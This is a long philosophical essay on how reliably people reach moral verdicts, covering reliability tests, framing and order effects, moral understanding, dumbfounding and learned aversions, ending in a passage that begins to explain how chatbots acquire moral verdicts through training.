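### A test without an answer key

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, thinks people can estimate such figures without assuming that any particular moral belief is true. If he is right, they can criticise a moral method without the moral premise that Berker thought such criticism always needs. The test has three steps:

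1. Identify the process that produced a moral belief, using the description that best predicts how often such beliefs are true.
2. Estimate the reliability of that process, either from the nonmoral beliefs it also produces or from how often its moral beliefs contradict each other.
3. Adjust confidence in the moral belief to match.

For the first step, Sinhababu borrows from Beebe, Kampa and Lyons, but he allows the reliability of a single process to vary. Eyesight, for example, is a single process that works well in daylight and badly in the dark. If people can recognise a frog at 20 metres by day but not by moonlight, we can predict that they will also fail on a moonless night. Similarly, Mira might weigh duties using a single process that becomes less reliable as cases become less familiar.

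The second step relies on induction. Ed has paid to have his head frozen after he dies, because he expects a future society to revive him. He admits that this is wishful thinking, and that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love, but he points out that it has never misled him about freezing his head. He should expect it to be just as unreliable there. Induction can also justify trust. Galileo's telescope was accurate about distant things on earth, so people had reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter long before anyone could send a spacecraft to check. In 1676 Ole Rømer used a telescope to time the eclipses of one of those moons, which led to an estimate of the speed of light within 30 per cent of the true value.

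In the simplest cases, the third step is to adopt the reliability of the process as one's confidence in the belief. If Ed has no evidence except wishful thinking, and one wishful belief in ten is true, he should be about 10 per cent confident. Other evidence complicates this. In Sinhababu's example, an urn holds 99 red marbles and one green one, and the light is so poor that a person sees colours correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Suppose she draws a marble that looks green. If her eyes are equally accurate about both colours and confuse them only with each other, the chance that it is green is

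(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.08.

The test does not depend on any particular theory of knowledge. Internalists also accept induction, so they can agree that someone who learns that a process is usually wrong should trust its next result less.

### Paying to save birds

Sinhababu's example of an unreliable process is intuitive thinking about large numbers. Many people asked to mark a million on a line from a thousand to a billion put it about halfway along, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. He suggests that the same process makes people insensitive to large amounts of harm, and he cites a study in which three groups said how much they would pay to save birds. The offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

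He describes these figures as medians and the birds as seabirds in an oil spill. In the original study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), the figures are means, and the birds are migrating ducks, geese and other waterfowl that died after landing in ponds of waste oil. If anything, the correction strengthens the result, because the median offer was $25 in all three groups, although the last group was asked about a hundred times as many birds as the first. The small differences between the means are no evidence that people cared about the number of birds. Each group made between 281 and 288 offers, which varied so widely that the standard error of the difference between the first and last means is about $15, while the difference itself is $8.

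The researchers recruited people in two shopping malls near Atlanta and described an imaginary regulation that would make oil companies cover the ponds with netting. Each person wrote down the most their household would agree to pay for this each year through higher prices. Exxon had commissioned the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when it expected the authorities to use such surveys to claim damages. The company therefore had a clear interest in the results, though one of the researchers later wrote that it did not influence the choice of topics or how they conducted the studies.

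The offers may not show a moral mistake. A family that can spare $80 a year for ducks can't offer $8,000 just because there are a hundred times as many ducks. The questionnaire also stated that 8.5 million waterfowl used the same migration route, and that the deaths were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of them. People who cared mainly about the survival of the population could reasonably have thought all three losses small. Desvousges and colleagues say their study does not determine why the offers didn't rise. Sinhababu accepts that his psychological explanations need more evidence and gives them mainly to illustrate the test.

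Still, it is hard to defend valuing a bird at 4 cents in one group and at less than a twentieth of a cent in another. If a general weakness with large numbers is responsible, it will mislead anyone who judges by feel how much 200,000 deaths matter, as people who weigh duties often have to. Someone who calculates outcomes can value one bird and multiply, which gives her method an advantage in cases with large numbers. But that advantage depends partly on the moral assumption that each death matters as much as the one before. People's mistakes with number lines suggest that their feelings about 200,000 deaths are untrustworthy, but not that those deaths are exactly 100 times as bad as 2,000.

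### Looking inward at pleasure

The reliable process in Sinhababu's paper is phenomenal introspection, or noticing what one's own experience is like. People are rarely wrong about whether a sound seems loud to them or a light seems bright. Some philosophers think people also notice through introspection that pleasure is good. Shelly Kagan, for instance, wrote that people who feel pleasure or pain find it "virtually self-evident" that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If the same process produces both kinds of belief, its success with sounds and lights is evidence that pleasure is good.

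Sinhababu then asks readers to imagine that all other basic moral beliefs come from emotional reactions, which lead people to contradict each other constantly. The test would support the belief that pleasure is good and give the other beliefs low probability. He concludes that the test would lead to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

It is doubtful that introspection yields even the first belief. A man who enjoys watching a rival fail can notice that the feeling is pleasant, and how strong it is, and still wonder whether it is good that he has it. He seems to need something besides introspection to answer that. Kahane similarly distinguishes knowing what pain feels like from knowing that it is bad.

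Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, this would not give calculation an advantage, because Ross believed it too. Someone who calculates also needs the principle that people ought to produce as much good as they can, and nobody discovers that by attending to a sensation. A lack of support for other moral beliefs also does not show that they are false. If the emotional process is no better than a coin toss, someone with no other evidence should be 50 per cent confident that promises matter in themselves. That is far too little confidence for knowledge, but it is a good reason to hesitate before breaking a promise.

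### From nonmoral to moral reliability

Sinhababu says that the step from nonmoral to moral beliefs assumes that the same process produces both, and that its success with one kind is a guide to its success with the other. He argues that philosophers of nearly every school already accept something like this. Huemer, for example, defends moral intuition partly by comparing it with mathematical intuition. J. L. Mackie, who thought all moral beliefs false, blamed a general tendency to project feelings onto things, as when people think a fungus is foul in itself because it disgusts them. The alternative would be a mental faculty that deals only with morality, and Sinhababu thinks critics would reasonably ask for evidence that people have one.

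The first assumption is plausible for many moral beliefs. The second is more doubtful, and Sinhababu himself gives an example that challenges it. Some psychologists think that the process by which people detect other human agents also makes them believe in gods. This process is very accurate about humans. By the reasoning that justified trusting the telescope, the process's success with humans would be evidence for gods, even if there are none. Sinhababu accepts this because he thinks any rule strict enough to block the inference would also have stopped people from trusting Galileo.

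When people know why a process succeeds on one subject, they can ask whether the same explanation applies to another. Light from Jupiter passes through a telescope's lenses in the same way as light from a ship, so whatever makes the telescope accurate about ships should make it accurate about Jupiter. Mira's eyes are accurate about the cyclist because he reflects light into them, but nobody has a comparable and widely accepted explanation of how she detects that she ought to help him. Success on other subjects may therefore be some evidence that her moral judgement is reliable, though weaker evidence than Galileo had.

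Feedback may be an even more important difference. A farmer who judges a bullock's weight by eye learned to do it by comparing his guesses with the scales. Suppose psychologists found that Mira weighs duties by the same process that the farmer uses to combine length, girth and breed. His success would still be a poor guide to hers, because she has never had a measure to check her judgements against. She has seen how people react when somebody breaks a promise, but their reactions are not a measure of what she ought to have done. On Lyons's or Sinhababu's own account of processes, the amount of correction a person received while learning could well affect reliability. If it does, reliability will differ between moral and nonmoral subjects, and the induction will fail.

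The step works for only some parts of outcome calculation. The examiner can compare Mira's forecasts with what happens and check her arithmetic, since neither is a moral matter. He can't do this for the values she puts in. A good record of predicting how many children a vaccine will save is no evidence that she is right about how much a broken promise matters.

People's initial confidence also matters. An error theorist who is 99 per cent sure that nothing is good is like the person with the urn. If introspection is 90 per cent reliable and indicates that pleasure is good, his confidence that it is good should rise from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. The test gives him no reason to think that anyone should have started with more confidence than he did.

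### Contradictory verdicts

The other way to estimate reliability uses moral disagreement and needs no step from nonmoral beliefs. If a process produces both the belief that an act is wrong and the belief that it is permissible, one of these beliefs is false. Sinhababu applies this to disagreement throughout human history, including disagreement about genocide, which many societies have approved of. He sets aside cases where people disagree only about nonmoral facts, such as whether a medicine is safe.

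He also uses contradictions to cast doubt on beliefs that nobody disputes. If one process produces all religious beliefs, and these conflict so often that the process must be unreliable, then people should also distrust the religious beliefs that everyone shares. The same argument about moral beliefs would cast doubt even on the verdict that Mira should stop for the cyclist. But the argument works only if the process is about equally reliable on disputed and undisputed questions. Eyewitnesses use their eyes both to spot a speeding car and to read its number plate, but they may agree about the car and contradict each other about the plate because the plate is much harder to make out.

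Psychologists can produce contradictions under better conditions by presenting the same choice to similar people in different ways. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 per cent chose the first. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 per cent of them chose the first, even though the programmes were the same.

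We can estimate how reliable these answers are without knowing which programme is better. If the first is better, the average success rate of the two groups is (72 + 22) ÷ 2 = 47 per cent. If the second is better, it is (28 + 78) ÷ 2 = 53 per cent. If they are equally good, as they would be if only the expected number of lives saved mattered, then everyone who thought one of them better was wrong. Whatever the right answer is, the students did little or no better than a coin toss. This assumes that both groups understood the facts in the same way. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, in which case some of the students were answering a different question.

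### Order and wording in moral dilemmas

Studies of trolley cases have found smaller effects. People who have just considered pushing the stranger off the footbridge tend to judge throwing the switch more harshly than people who consider the switch first. The order has less effect on their judgements about the footbridge. The switch case is the same in either order, so whether throwing it is right can't depend on which case someone saw first, although considering the footbridge might draw attention to something that does matter.

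The order in which people consider moral cases affects philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, according to an online study reported in 2012 by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. The study compared 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 with graduate degrees in other subjects and 1,389 without an advanced degree. Participants rated acts on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The researchers varied the order of paired cases about using a person as a means, about harming as opposed to failing to help, and about moral luck, where two people behave equally carelessly but only one causes harm. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them had apparently adopted a principle to fit ratings that depended on the order.

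In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were as susceptible as the rest. This is troubling for Ross, who took the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people as his data, though those convictions concerned promises and debts more than trolley cases.

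Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that such findings do not show moral intuitions to be generally unreliable. She was replying to Sinnott-Armstrong, who had used the findings to argue that nobody should trust an intuition without confirmation. Her main point is that an average rating can move without many people changing their verdict. Someone who rates an act 6 instead of 5 on a scale of badness still thinks it bad. She argued that reliability depends on how often a change of order or wording would reverse a person's verdict. She estimated from the published studies that about 80 per cent of intuitions would stay the same.

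If 20 verdicts in 100 change when the wording changes, average reliability can't be higher than 90 per cent, just as it couldn't be if two methods disagreed on 20 questions in 100. Reliability of 90 per cent is high enough for many of the beliefs to be knowledge. But most of these experiments compare different groups of people, so they detect only the net change. If ten people would switch from "wrong" to "permissible" and ten others would switch the opposite way, the groups will look the same, so the true proportion of unstable verdicts could be higher than the studies suggest.

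In 2021 Kelsey McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and others combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether describing outcomes as gains or as losses affects moral judgements. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was 0.50 of a standard deviation, which fell to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Suppose that people's attitudes follow a bell curve, and that the averages for the two wordings lie equally far on either side of the line between "wrong" and "permissible". An effect of 0.50 would then mean that about 40 per cent of people call the act wrong with one wording and 60 per cent with the other. An effect of 0.22 would mean about 46 and 54 per cent.

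Several well-known experiments seemed to show that a bad smell or a disgusting film makes people judge others more harshly. But in 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies and found an average effect of only 0.11 of a standard deviation, which fell to about zero when they allowed for unpublished results.

These figures mostly concern difficult cases, which researchers choose because people's opinions about them are easy to change. Nobody has found a wording that makes most people think Mira should leave the cyclist in the road. Everyday verdicts are therefore probably steadier than the studies suggest. Averages also hide the difference between routine and novel cases that caused the problem in Mira's table. Eighty per cent stability overall might mean perfect stability on half the questions and 60 per cent on the rest.

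### Stable but wrong

A reliable method has to be fairly stable. If Mira judges the same 100 cases twice and makes five mistakes each time, at most ten of her verdicts can differ. If an examiner finds that 30 differ, he knows she is less reliable than that. But if none of her verdicts changes, he can't tell how reliable she is, because she may be right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

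Desvousges and colleagues make a similar point about surveys. John Loomis posted the same questionnaire to the same people in April 1986 and January 1987, asking what they would pay to preserve Mono Lake in California. The two sets of answers were quite similar, with a correlation of about 0.70. Desvousges and colleagues observe that this does not imply that the answers correctly measured what the lake was worth to people.

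Anyone who follows an explicit rule will therefore do well in experiments on order and wording, whatever the rule is. A person who always saves the greater number will give the same answer about the switch before and after she considers the footbridge, and so will a person who never kills anybody. A slaveholder who always sided with the owner would be just as consistent. Ross and his utilitarian opponents disagreed about the promise worth 1,000 units, so at least one side was wrong, although both gave consistent answers.

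Mira's examiner can still tell her something useful without an answer key. If half her verdicts on novel cases change when she sees the cases again, she is right about such cases at most three times in four on average. If her verdicts on routine cases never change, he can tell her only that she has passed a consistency test she could have failed.

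## Whether a knower must be able to state reasons

Mira's examiner can test whether she is consistent without asking her to explain any of her verdicts. Suppose she passes, and one of her steady verdicts is that it would be wrong to repeat what a friend told her in confidence. When he asks why, she says she can't explain it, but it would be wrong. He may doubt that she ever knew it was.

In doubting Mira, the examiner conflates knowing that repeating the secret would be wrong, knowing why (perhaps because her friend trusted her to keep quiet), and being able to say why. A small boy whose mother has told him not to repeat secrets may know that it is wrong but not why, and an adult may know why but be unable to put it into words. People can also state a good reason that had no influence on their verdict, as Greene's Alice does when she praises the wit of people she liked for being tall. Even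 a fluent answer from Mira would therefore not have shown the examiner what produced her verdict.

Neither externalists nor most internalists require a knower to state reasons, and if Williamson's regress argument is sound, some moral verdicts don't rest on an argument that could be stated. Williamson adds that a morally competent person can sometimes see that an act, such as a kicking, was wrong, just as a strong chess player can see that a position is a win for Black. In his view, anyone who sees that something is so knows it. The demand that people state their reasons is more plausible if it concerns something other than knowledge.

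### Moral understanding

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argued that moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong, matters more in moral thinking than knowledge does. In one of her examples, Mary, who has thought a great deal about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her. Hills accepts that, if Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and even knows why. But Eleanor can't say whether it would be wrong to eat fish, or animals reared in better conditions.

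In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) describes the grasp that Eleanor lacks as a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the verdict from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the verdict, and she can do both in similar cases. Hills compares this to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practice and rarely by listening to instructions.

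Hills values understanding because it helps people to judge new cases, and also because she links it to moral worth. Kant held that a shopkeeper's act of giving the right change has moral worth if she does it out of duty, but not if she does it out of self-interest. Hills imagines a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told her it was right. She may mean well, but she does not act on the reasons that make the act right, so Hills denies that her act has moral worth. Julia Markovits disagrees. She thinks that people who follow moral advice can do the right thing for the right reason, just as a patient can have a good reason to take a medicine on her doctor's word. Hills answers that this view makes it hard to say what the adviser has that the follower lacks.

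Hills also thinks people can understand why something is so without knowing why. Suppose a school receives a batch of history books, all wildly inaccurate except one, and by chance you get the accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. According to Hills, you don't know that he was responsible for those deaths, because you could easily have been given a different book, and so you don't know why he was evil. But you can draw the right conclusion from the right reason, so she thinks you understand why he was evil.

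### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Paulina Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, replies that reaching a true belief by using an ability is not always enough. Suppose someone looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is a red apple in front of her. There is one, hidden inside the box. She used her eyesight and her belief is true, but she does not see an apple. Similarly, the pupil with the good book may have shown a general capacity for moral understanding without understanding this particular fact. Amber Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, compares the case to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. Readers can see the pupil as lucky to have the book and deny him both knowledge and understanding, or see him as having a good book and grant him both. Riaz thinks Hills gets her result by switching from one view to the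 other halfway through.

Both critics hold that understanding why an act is wrong consists of knowledge. For Sliwa, the difference between Mary and Eleanor is how much they know. Mary knows how farmers keep and slaughter animals and which kinds of cruelty actually occur, while Eleanor knows only that some cruelty does. That would explain why Eleanor can't answer the question about fish. It also explains why people readily say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. How much a person must know to count as understanding depends on whom we compare her with, just as a drawer may count as empty until someone compares it with a vacuum chamber.

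Sliwa uses two further cases to argue that it matters little whether people draw the moral conclusion for themselves. Yasmin half-listened to a documentary in the car, remembers hearing that farming is cruel, and infers that eating meat is wrong. She draws this conclusion herself but hardly understands the issue. Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and is wondering whether to say so. He sees that honesty could protect his friend but also damage the friendship, and he cannot tell which matters more. Someone he trusts tells him, correctly, that the reasons for honesty are stronger. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands why he should speak, although he needed help with the step that Hills expects him to take alone.

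The case of Samir is less clear than Sliwa suggests. He knows what counts on each side, but if another friend asked him a similar question next week, he might need to go back to his adviser. Ross would say that weighing the considerations was the hard part. Samir seems to understand the relevant duties but not why one of them takes priority.

Sliwa and Riaz are more persuasive about people who can't put what they know into words. Sliwa points out that before "stalking" became a common term in the early 1990s, a victim could know well how somebody was wronging her and still be unable to convey it fully. Riaz describes Sara, who has little education but has spent years listening to people's troubles, advising them and seeing what came of it. Her advice is nearly always good, but she can say little to support it beyond that something is fishy. Riaz calls such people silent experts. Riaz's other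 example, Tara, talks fluently, but she lives in a very religious society and expresses her real reasons in terms of oracles and the will of a deity. On Hills's conditions, neither woman understands much. Riaz thinks both understand a great deal, because that best explains their good judgement.

Riaz supports this with a well-known story about specialists who saw a supposedly ancient Greek statue that the Getty Museum was about to buy. They sensed at once that something was wrong with it but couldn't immediately say what. The example is slightly awkward because the museum long labelled the statue as either Greek or a modern forgery, so nobody had fully confirmed that the experts were right. It is even harder to confirm that Sara is right, and Riaz admits that her argument assumes people can at least sometimes check whether a moral expert is right.

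This dispute gives little support to the examiner's doubt about Mira. Hills thinks understanding requires the ability to explain, and her critics disagree, but neither side claims that people must be able to explain why an act is wrong in order to know that it is.

### Following a wise adviser

Hills calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure moral testimony", and many philosophers find accepting it somewhat odd. Williamson finds it much less odd. He imagines a woman of wide experience whom people often consult in difficult conflicts. Almost everyone agrees afterwards that her advice has led to fair and reasonable results. Someone facing a hard decision asks her what to do and follows her advice without second-guessing it.

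If a critic calls this spineless, Williamson's adviser-follower can answer that the decision affects other people, and that he owes it to them to do what is most likely to be right, even if it makes him less independent. If he judges such conflicts correctly 70 times in 100 and the woman does so 90 times, insisting on his own judgement would mean 20 more mistakes in every 100 decisions, most of them harming somebody else. He probably won't understand why her answer is best, but Williamson points out that he wouldn't come to understand it by ignoring her.

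Hills agrees that some people should do as they are told. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but recognises only the crudest kinds. When several women tell him that a man is sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Hills thinks someone with Peter's weakness is right to do this, but that a fully virtuous person would rarely need to. She also doubts that a suitable adviser is very hard to find, since the adviser only has to be right about this question, not about every moral question.

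The main drawback of bare advice is that it covers only the cases the adviser has considered. If the wise woman dies, her follower knows what she told him but not what to do in the next conflict. Conversation can teach more than bare advice. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that people can gain understanding from others when speaker and listener work together. Sliwa thinks that after several weeks of talking to Mary, Eleanor might not only know that eating meat is wrong but also understand why.

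### People who run out of reasons

In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy, reported an experiment in which they interviewed 30 University of Virginia students about several stories. In the most famous one, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a student gave a reason for condemning them, the interviewer argued against it, often by pointing to a detail of the story. According to the philosopher Jesse Prinz's summary, 80 per cent of the students thought the act was wrong, and only 17 per cent changed their verdict under questioning. Many of the others admitted they couldn't explain their verdict but still said the act was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding. The study was small and never formally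 published, but it became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that people judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

Edward Royzman and colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. In their experiments, people tended not to believe the story's claim that what Julie and Mark did was harmless. They therefore had a reason for their verdict, which the interviewer had refused to accept. The researchers could still manoeuvre participants into looking dumbfounded, but the participants took back their admissions afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for people's beliefs about harm and about the norm against incest, the rate of dumbfounding was not distinguishable from zero.

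In 2019 Matthew Stanley and colleagues tested a related explanation, that people condemn such acts because the acts could easily have caused harm, even if they didn't. Participants judged an act more wrong the more likely they thought it had been to cause harm. Drawing their attention to harms that might have happened made their judgements harsher.

Neither study settles the question. Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected in 2020 that people who tick a box saying the act was harmful may have adopted that reason only after judging it. They counted a reason as a person's own only if she had also mentioned it unprompted, and in two of their three studies they checked whether she applied it consistently elsewhere. Few people met these criteria, and some dumbfounding reappeared. The objection is fair, because endorsing a reason is weak evidence that it produced the verdict. But someone may respond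 to a risk without being able to mention it, as Sliwa and Riaz would expect.

A person's failure to give reasons in an interview is therefore weak evidence that they lack moral knowledge. Riaz's Sara would soon run out of reasons if a clever student argued with her, and so would a man who had grown up despising foreigners and simply felt that they shouldn't marry his neighbours. The two differ in how they acquired their reactions and how often those reactions are right.

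### Learning a verdict without its reasons

Fiery Cushman suggested in 2013 that people evaluate acts in two ways, which psychologists and computer scientists already distinguished in other kinds of learning. A person may predict the outcomes of each act and compare them. This is called model-based learning, because it relies on a model of what leads to what. Or she may attach a value directly to a type of act, according to how it has turned out for her before. This is model-free learning, and a simple version of it follows the rule

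new value = old value + a × (result − old value),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much she learns each time.

Suppose that breaking a promise starts with a value of 0 for Mira as a child, that a is 0.2, and that each time she breaks one, somebody gets angry with her, an outcome worth −10. The value falls to −2 after the first broken promise, to −3.6 after the second, and to about −8.9 after the tenth. By then she feels strongly reluctant to break promises. But the rule stores only the current value, not the occasions that produced it or what was bad about them, so she may have nothing to report when the examiner asks why.

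The stored value can also outlast its usefulness. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets sickening to them. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less afterwards, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing much as before. People may show something similar. In an experiment Cushman and his colleagues published in 2012, participants pretended to harm the experimenter, for instance by firing a fake gun at him. They knew nobody would get hurt, but they showed more physical signs of stress than when they watched someone else do the same thing. Cushman thinks this sort of reaction to the act itself helps explain why people won't push the stranger off the footbridge, even though a prediction of outcomes favours saving the five.

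Cushman's two kinds of value do not quite match the two moral methods. Somebody weighing duties considers the reasons for and against an act, which a single stored number can't represent. Model-free learning also isn't a guide to morality as such. If neighbours punished a boy for eating with slaves, he would become reluctant to do it by the same learning rule, and just as strongly, as if they had punished him for something wrong.

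Peter Railton's *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) gives more credit to judgements made without stated reasons. He thinks feelings belong to a learning system that builds up expectations about people and situations and can compare possible acts by simulating their results, mostly without the person's awareness. Suppose Mira is halfway through a joke at dinner when she senses that the ending will hurt one of the guests, and she changes it. She has never told this joke to these people, so she can't be relying on a value stored from doing so before. If Railton is right, a person's verdict may depend on predicted outcomes that they couldn't list.

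He applies this idea to Julie and Mark by comparing them to a brother and sister who play Russian roulette for fun and come away unhurt. Nobody would say that the game was fine because the gun didn't go off. People who condemn Julie and Mark may be sensitive to a similar risk, and the interviewer's assurance that everything turned out well does not show that there was no risk.

Railton treats this sensitivity as a trained skill, so its quality depends on the training. Mira can usually see in people's faces when she has hurt them, but she can't see there how much their hurt matters compared with a promise.

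### When quick rules fail

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Moral Heuristics* (2005) that many moral intuitions are heuristics, quick rules that work well in most cases and go wrong in others. One of his examples comes from a study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two airbags. With one, a driver in a serious crash has a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the other, the chance is 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the force of the airbag will kill her. Most people chose the first, which nearly doubles their risk. Sunstein suggests that they were following a rule against tolerating betrayal, and that this rule is useful for dealing with treacherous people but not with safety equipment.

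Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objects to treating heuristics as second-best to calculation. He argues that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use it. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported that about 12 per cent of Germans had agreed to donate their organs, while more than 99 per cent of Austrians counted as donors, because Austrian law presumed consent unless a person refused. Gigerenzer thinks most people in both countries followed the same rule of leaving the default alone. To increase donations, he would change the default rather than teach people to calculate. He adds that when the future is very uncertain, a rule that uses a few good cues can predict better than a complicated calculation, because the calculation may fit chance patterns in past experience.

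Sunstein accepts that heuristics usually work, and Gigerenzer accepts that they fail in the wrong surroundings, so they differ mainly about the remedy. Sunstein's argument works best where people agree on the aim. Everyone choosing an airbag wants to survive, so it is fairly easy to call the popular choice a mistake. If he said that refusing to break a promise for one extra unit of good was also a misfire, Ross would answer that a promise matters in itself, rather than as a cue for something else that matters.

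### A learned aversion to breaking promises

Suppose Mira's childhood has left her with a strong aversion to breaking promises, and she judges entirely by it, so she always concludes that she ought to keep her word. Over several years she makes 1,000 promises. Nothing unusual happens in nearly all of them, but in 30, keeping the promise would put somebody in danger. Suppose also that Ross and his utilitarian opponents agree about these cases.

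| Kind of case | Promises | Keeping it is right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 970 | 960 | 99% |
| Dangerous | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 963 | 96% |

Suppose a woman has promised to return a library book for a neighbour on Tuesday, and she feels she must. Her judgement is true, it comes from a reaction that is right 99 times in 100 in cases like this, and it could not easily have been false. An externalist can say that she knows she ought to return the book, even if the only reason she can give is that she promised, or she can give no reason at all.

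She has also promised to give a friend his car keys whenever he asks for them, and one night he asks for them drunk. She feels the same reluctance to break her word and concludes that she ought to hand them over. Her conclusion is false, so she doesn't know it, however sure she is. In three of the dangerous cases, keeping the promise is right, perhaps because the friend has arranged for someone else to drive him home and only wants to get his coat from the car. If she hands over the keys without knowing this, her verdict is true by luck, because the same feeling would have led her to a false verdict in the other 27.

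In a harder case between these, the friend is sober when he asks for his keys, but he very nearly started drinking at the party an hour earlier. Mira is right to return them, though she would have done so even if he had been drunk. Whether she knows that she ought to return them depends on how easily he could have been drunk, and her position is much like Henry's among the barn façades.

Hills can explain what Mira lacks even when Mira does know. Mira can't draw the right conclusion when she moves from the case of the book to the similar case of the keys. A person who understood why promises matter would see that the friend made Mira promise for his own benefit, and that giving him the keys now would not benefit him.

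### Noticing signs of error

Mira might judge better, even without learning to explain her verdicts, if she could notice when her aversion is likely to mislead her. Hutton (2025) develops this idea for emotions in general in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*. He grants that upbringing, hangovers, bad moods and noisy neighbours make people's emotions unreliable guides to right and wrong. But he argues that people's beliefs can still be reliable if they withhold judgement when there are signs that an emotion is wrong.

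He starts with an example about eyesight. Amina and Saira both see accurately 99 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent of the time at night, and each has 500 visual experiences in each condition. Amina believes everything she sees, so 745 of her 1,000 beliefs are true. Saira believes her eyes only by day, so she forms 500 beliefs, of which 495 are true. Her beliefs are therefore 99 per cent reliable, although her eyes are no better than Amina's.

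For emotions, the signs are less obvious than nightfall. Hutton suggests embarrassment at one's own indignation, a feeling of doubt, a mood with no apparent cause, a conflict with other beliefs, and the reactions of other people. Suppose that 800 of Amina's 1,000 emotional reactions are right and 200 are wrong. She feels embarrassed about 160 of the wrong ones and 40 of the right ones, and draws no conclusion from these. She then has 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so she is 95 per cent reliable. If she also withholds judgement whenever she feels doubtful, she has 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones on Hutton's figures, which raises her reliability to 98.9 per cent.

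The second improvement assumes that embarrassment and doubt detect wrong reactions independently, which Hutton does not emphasise. In his figures, embarrassment catches 80 per cent of the wrong reactions, and doubt then catches 80 per cent of those that remain. The two feelings may not be independent, however. A man brought up to despise gay people may feel indignant when he sees two men kissing, without embarrassment or doubt, because the same upbringing shaped all three feelings. Other people's reactions might be a better check. In another of Hutton's examples, two people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing a sign of error, so at least one of them will notice it 99.75 per cent of the time. But friends who grew up in the same town will tend to miss the same things.

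Hutton accepts much of this. He says his account does not help people with a thoroughly bad moral upbringing, or people whose mistaken emotions come with too few signs. He also concedes that if act utilitarianism were correct, everybody's emotions might be misleading beyond repair. His argument therefore can't settle the dispute between Singer and Ross, but it does show how a person whose emotions are fairly good to begin with could form much more reliable beliefs from them.

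Mira is such a person. Suppose she now stops to think whenever keeping a promise makes her uneasy. In the dangerous cases, she feels uneasy in 24 of the 27 where keeping it would be wrong and in one of the three where it would be right. In the ordinary cases, she feels uneasy in five of the ten where keeping it would be wrong and in 40 of the 960 where it would be right. She trusts her aversion in the remaining 930 cases and is right in 922 of them, so her reliability rises from 96 to 99 per cent. But she is right in only two of the five dangerous cases where she feels no unease, and her better overall record does not give her knowledge in those cases.

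Her unease prevents 24 false beliefs about dangerous promises, including the belief that she ought to hand over the keys. But she can't tell from her unease what to do instead. To find out, she has to predict what her friend will do with the car, consider what her promise was for, or ask somebody with better judgement.

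## Moral verdicts that AI systems learn from training

Mira could also type her question about the car keys into a chatbot. It would almost certainly answer that she should not hand them over and list some reasons. The answer is right, but nobody programmed the chatbot with Ross's duties or a formula for adding up outcomes, and the reasons it lists may have had no part in producing the answer. Whether Mira or the chatbot then knows what she should do depends partly on where such answers come from.

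### How training produces a verdict

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or part of a word, that could come next. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. People have often written that drunk drivers kill, and have seldom recommended giving drunk people their car keys, so the model comes to favour sentences that condemn handing over the keys. This training rewards accurate predictions of what people write, whether or not it is true.

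Developers then tune the model to give useful answers. They usually train it on examples of good answers first, and then ask people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. In a common method, every answer gets a score, which the developers fit to the raters' choices. If two answers have scores a and b, the chance that a rater prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

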